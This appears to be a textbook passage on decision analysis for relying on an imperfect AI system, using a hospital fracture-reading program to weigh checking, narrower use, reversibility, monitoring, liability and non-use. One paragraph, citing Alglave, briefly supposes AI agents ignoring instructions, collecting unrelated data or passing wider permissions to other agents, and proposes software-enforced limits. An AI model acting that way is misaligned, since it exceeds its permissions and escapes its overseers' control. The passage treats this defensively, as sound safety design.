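How much to spend on testing also depends on how often people will use the system. Suppose a hospital thinks a program is equally likely to be right 99% or 81% of the time, and that a right answer again gains 1 while a wrong one loses 9. The average accuracy is 90%, so the hospital expects neither to gain nor to lose by relying on the program. If a test revealed the true figure, the hospital could use the good program, gaining an average of 0.9 per use, and reject the bad one. Since the two are equally likely, the test is worth an average of 0.45 per use, or 4,500 over 10,000 uses but only 0.9 over two.

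### What to do when the evidence falls short

Suppose the best estimate of the fracture program's accuracy is 85%, and the threshold is 90%. The hospital then has several options besides relying on the program anyway.

| Option | Protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check each output | Errors that the checker can notice | Time spent on every case |
| Narrow the use | Weakness on particular kinds of cases | No help with the other cases, and more testing to find out which are safe |
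| Keep actions reversible | Lasting harm from errors that somebody notices in time | Delays and backups |
| Monitor a sample | A later decline in quality | Staff time, and harm before anybody notices |
| Make the supplier liable | Uncompensated losses and careless suppliers | Higher prices and legal disputes |
| Do not use the system | All of the system's errors | The system's benefits |

**Checking.** Suppose each check lowers the result by 0.2, and checking catches 80% of the program's errors without rejecting any correct outputs. If doctors can discard the errors they catch with no further loss, the average result rises from −0.5 to 0.85 − 0.15 × 0.2 × 9 − 0.2 = 0.38. If checking catches only 39% of the errors, the share of hidden defects that programmers fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the average result is −0.17. Checking has to catch about 52% of the errors to break even.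 A hospital should therefore measure what share of errors its checkers catch before it relies on them.

**Narrower use.** The overall figure of 85% may be an average of 95% accuracy on common fractures, which make up 60% of cases, and 70% on the rest. If the hospital used the program only for common fractures, it would gain 0.5 on each of them, but it would have to diagnose the others some other way.

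Such limits are harder to set for AI agents, which can take actions as well as give answers. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, the computer scientist Jade Alglave (2026) imagines her grandmother renewing a passport through an agent. Alglave wants developers to fix in advance what an agent can see, which tools it can use and when it has to stop. The agent should not be able to start collecting unrelated data or pass wider permissions to another agent. Because language models may not follow their instructions, she argues that the software around the model should enforce these limits. A narrow agent is less useful, since the grandmother has to submit the form herself if the agent cannot.

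**Reversible actions.** If the hospital could undo enough of the damage to cut the loss from 9 to 3, the threshold would fall to 0.75, and the same 85% program would gain 0.4 per use. A clinic might use a removable splint until a specialist has seen the image, and an agent could save an email as a draft instead of sending it. These measures protect people only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and nobody can reverse an operation or take back a confidential record that a stranger has read.

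Alglave also wants people to take over manually when a system is uncertain or fails, which requires staff to stay available and keep their skills. Durán's account of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors gave patients overdoses, shows the danger of having no backup. The machine had no redundant safety mechanism to stop a software failure from becoming a catastrophe, its error messages were often cryptic, and its operators had too little training to respond to them.

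Regular checks on a sample can reveal that a program's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%, though they cannot make an 85% program good enough. Suppose the program reads 1,000 images a week, a specialist reviews 50 at random, and six or more errors trigger an investigation. While the program is right 95% of the time, about 4% of weeks will produce a false alarm. If its accuracy falls to 85%, there is a 78% chance of an alarm in the first week. By the end of that week, the program will have made about 100 more errors than usual. A larger or more frequent sample would shorten the delay but take more of the specialist's time.

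If the supplier were liable to the hospital for 6 per error, the hospital's own loss from each error would fall from 9 to 3, and its threshold would fall to 0.75. But a misdiagnosed fracture would do as much total harm as before. Liability helps patients mainly by changing what suppliers do. The supplier would pay an average of 0.9 per use at an error rate of 15%, compared with 0.3 at 5%, so it would have a reason to improve the program or withdraw it.

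The supplier will probably raise its price to cover these payments, and a small company may be unable to make them. The hospital and the supplier may also dispute who was responsible for a mistake, particularly if a doctor approved the output. A hospital that expects compensation has less reason to check carefully. Alglave includes a practical way to seek correction among the things a trustworthy agent needs, and notes that engineers cannot provide it without legal and regulatory support.

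Not using the system is the safest choice only if the alternative is better. The threshold of 0.9 is right only if the average result without the program is 0, but somebody still has to diagnose the patient. If a tired junior doctor would be right 80% of the time, the average result without the program is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is worse than the program's −0.5. If a specialist on duty would be right 92% of the time, the average is 0.2, and the hospital should not use the program.
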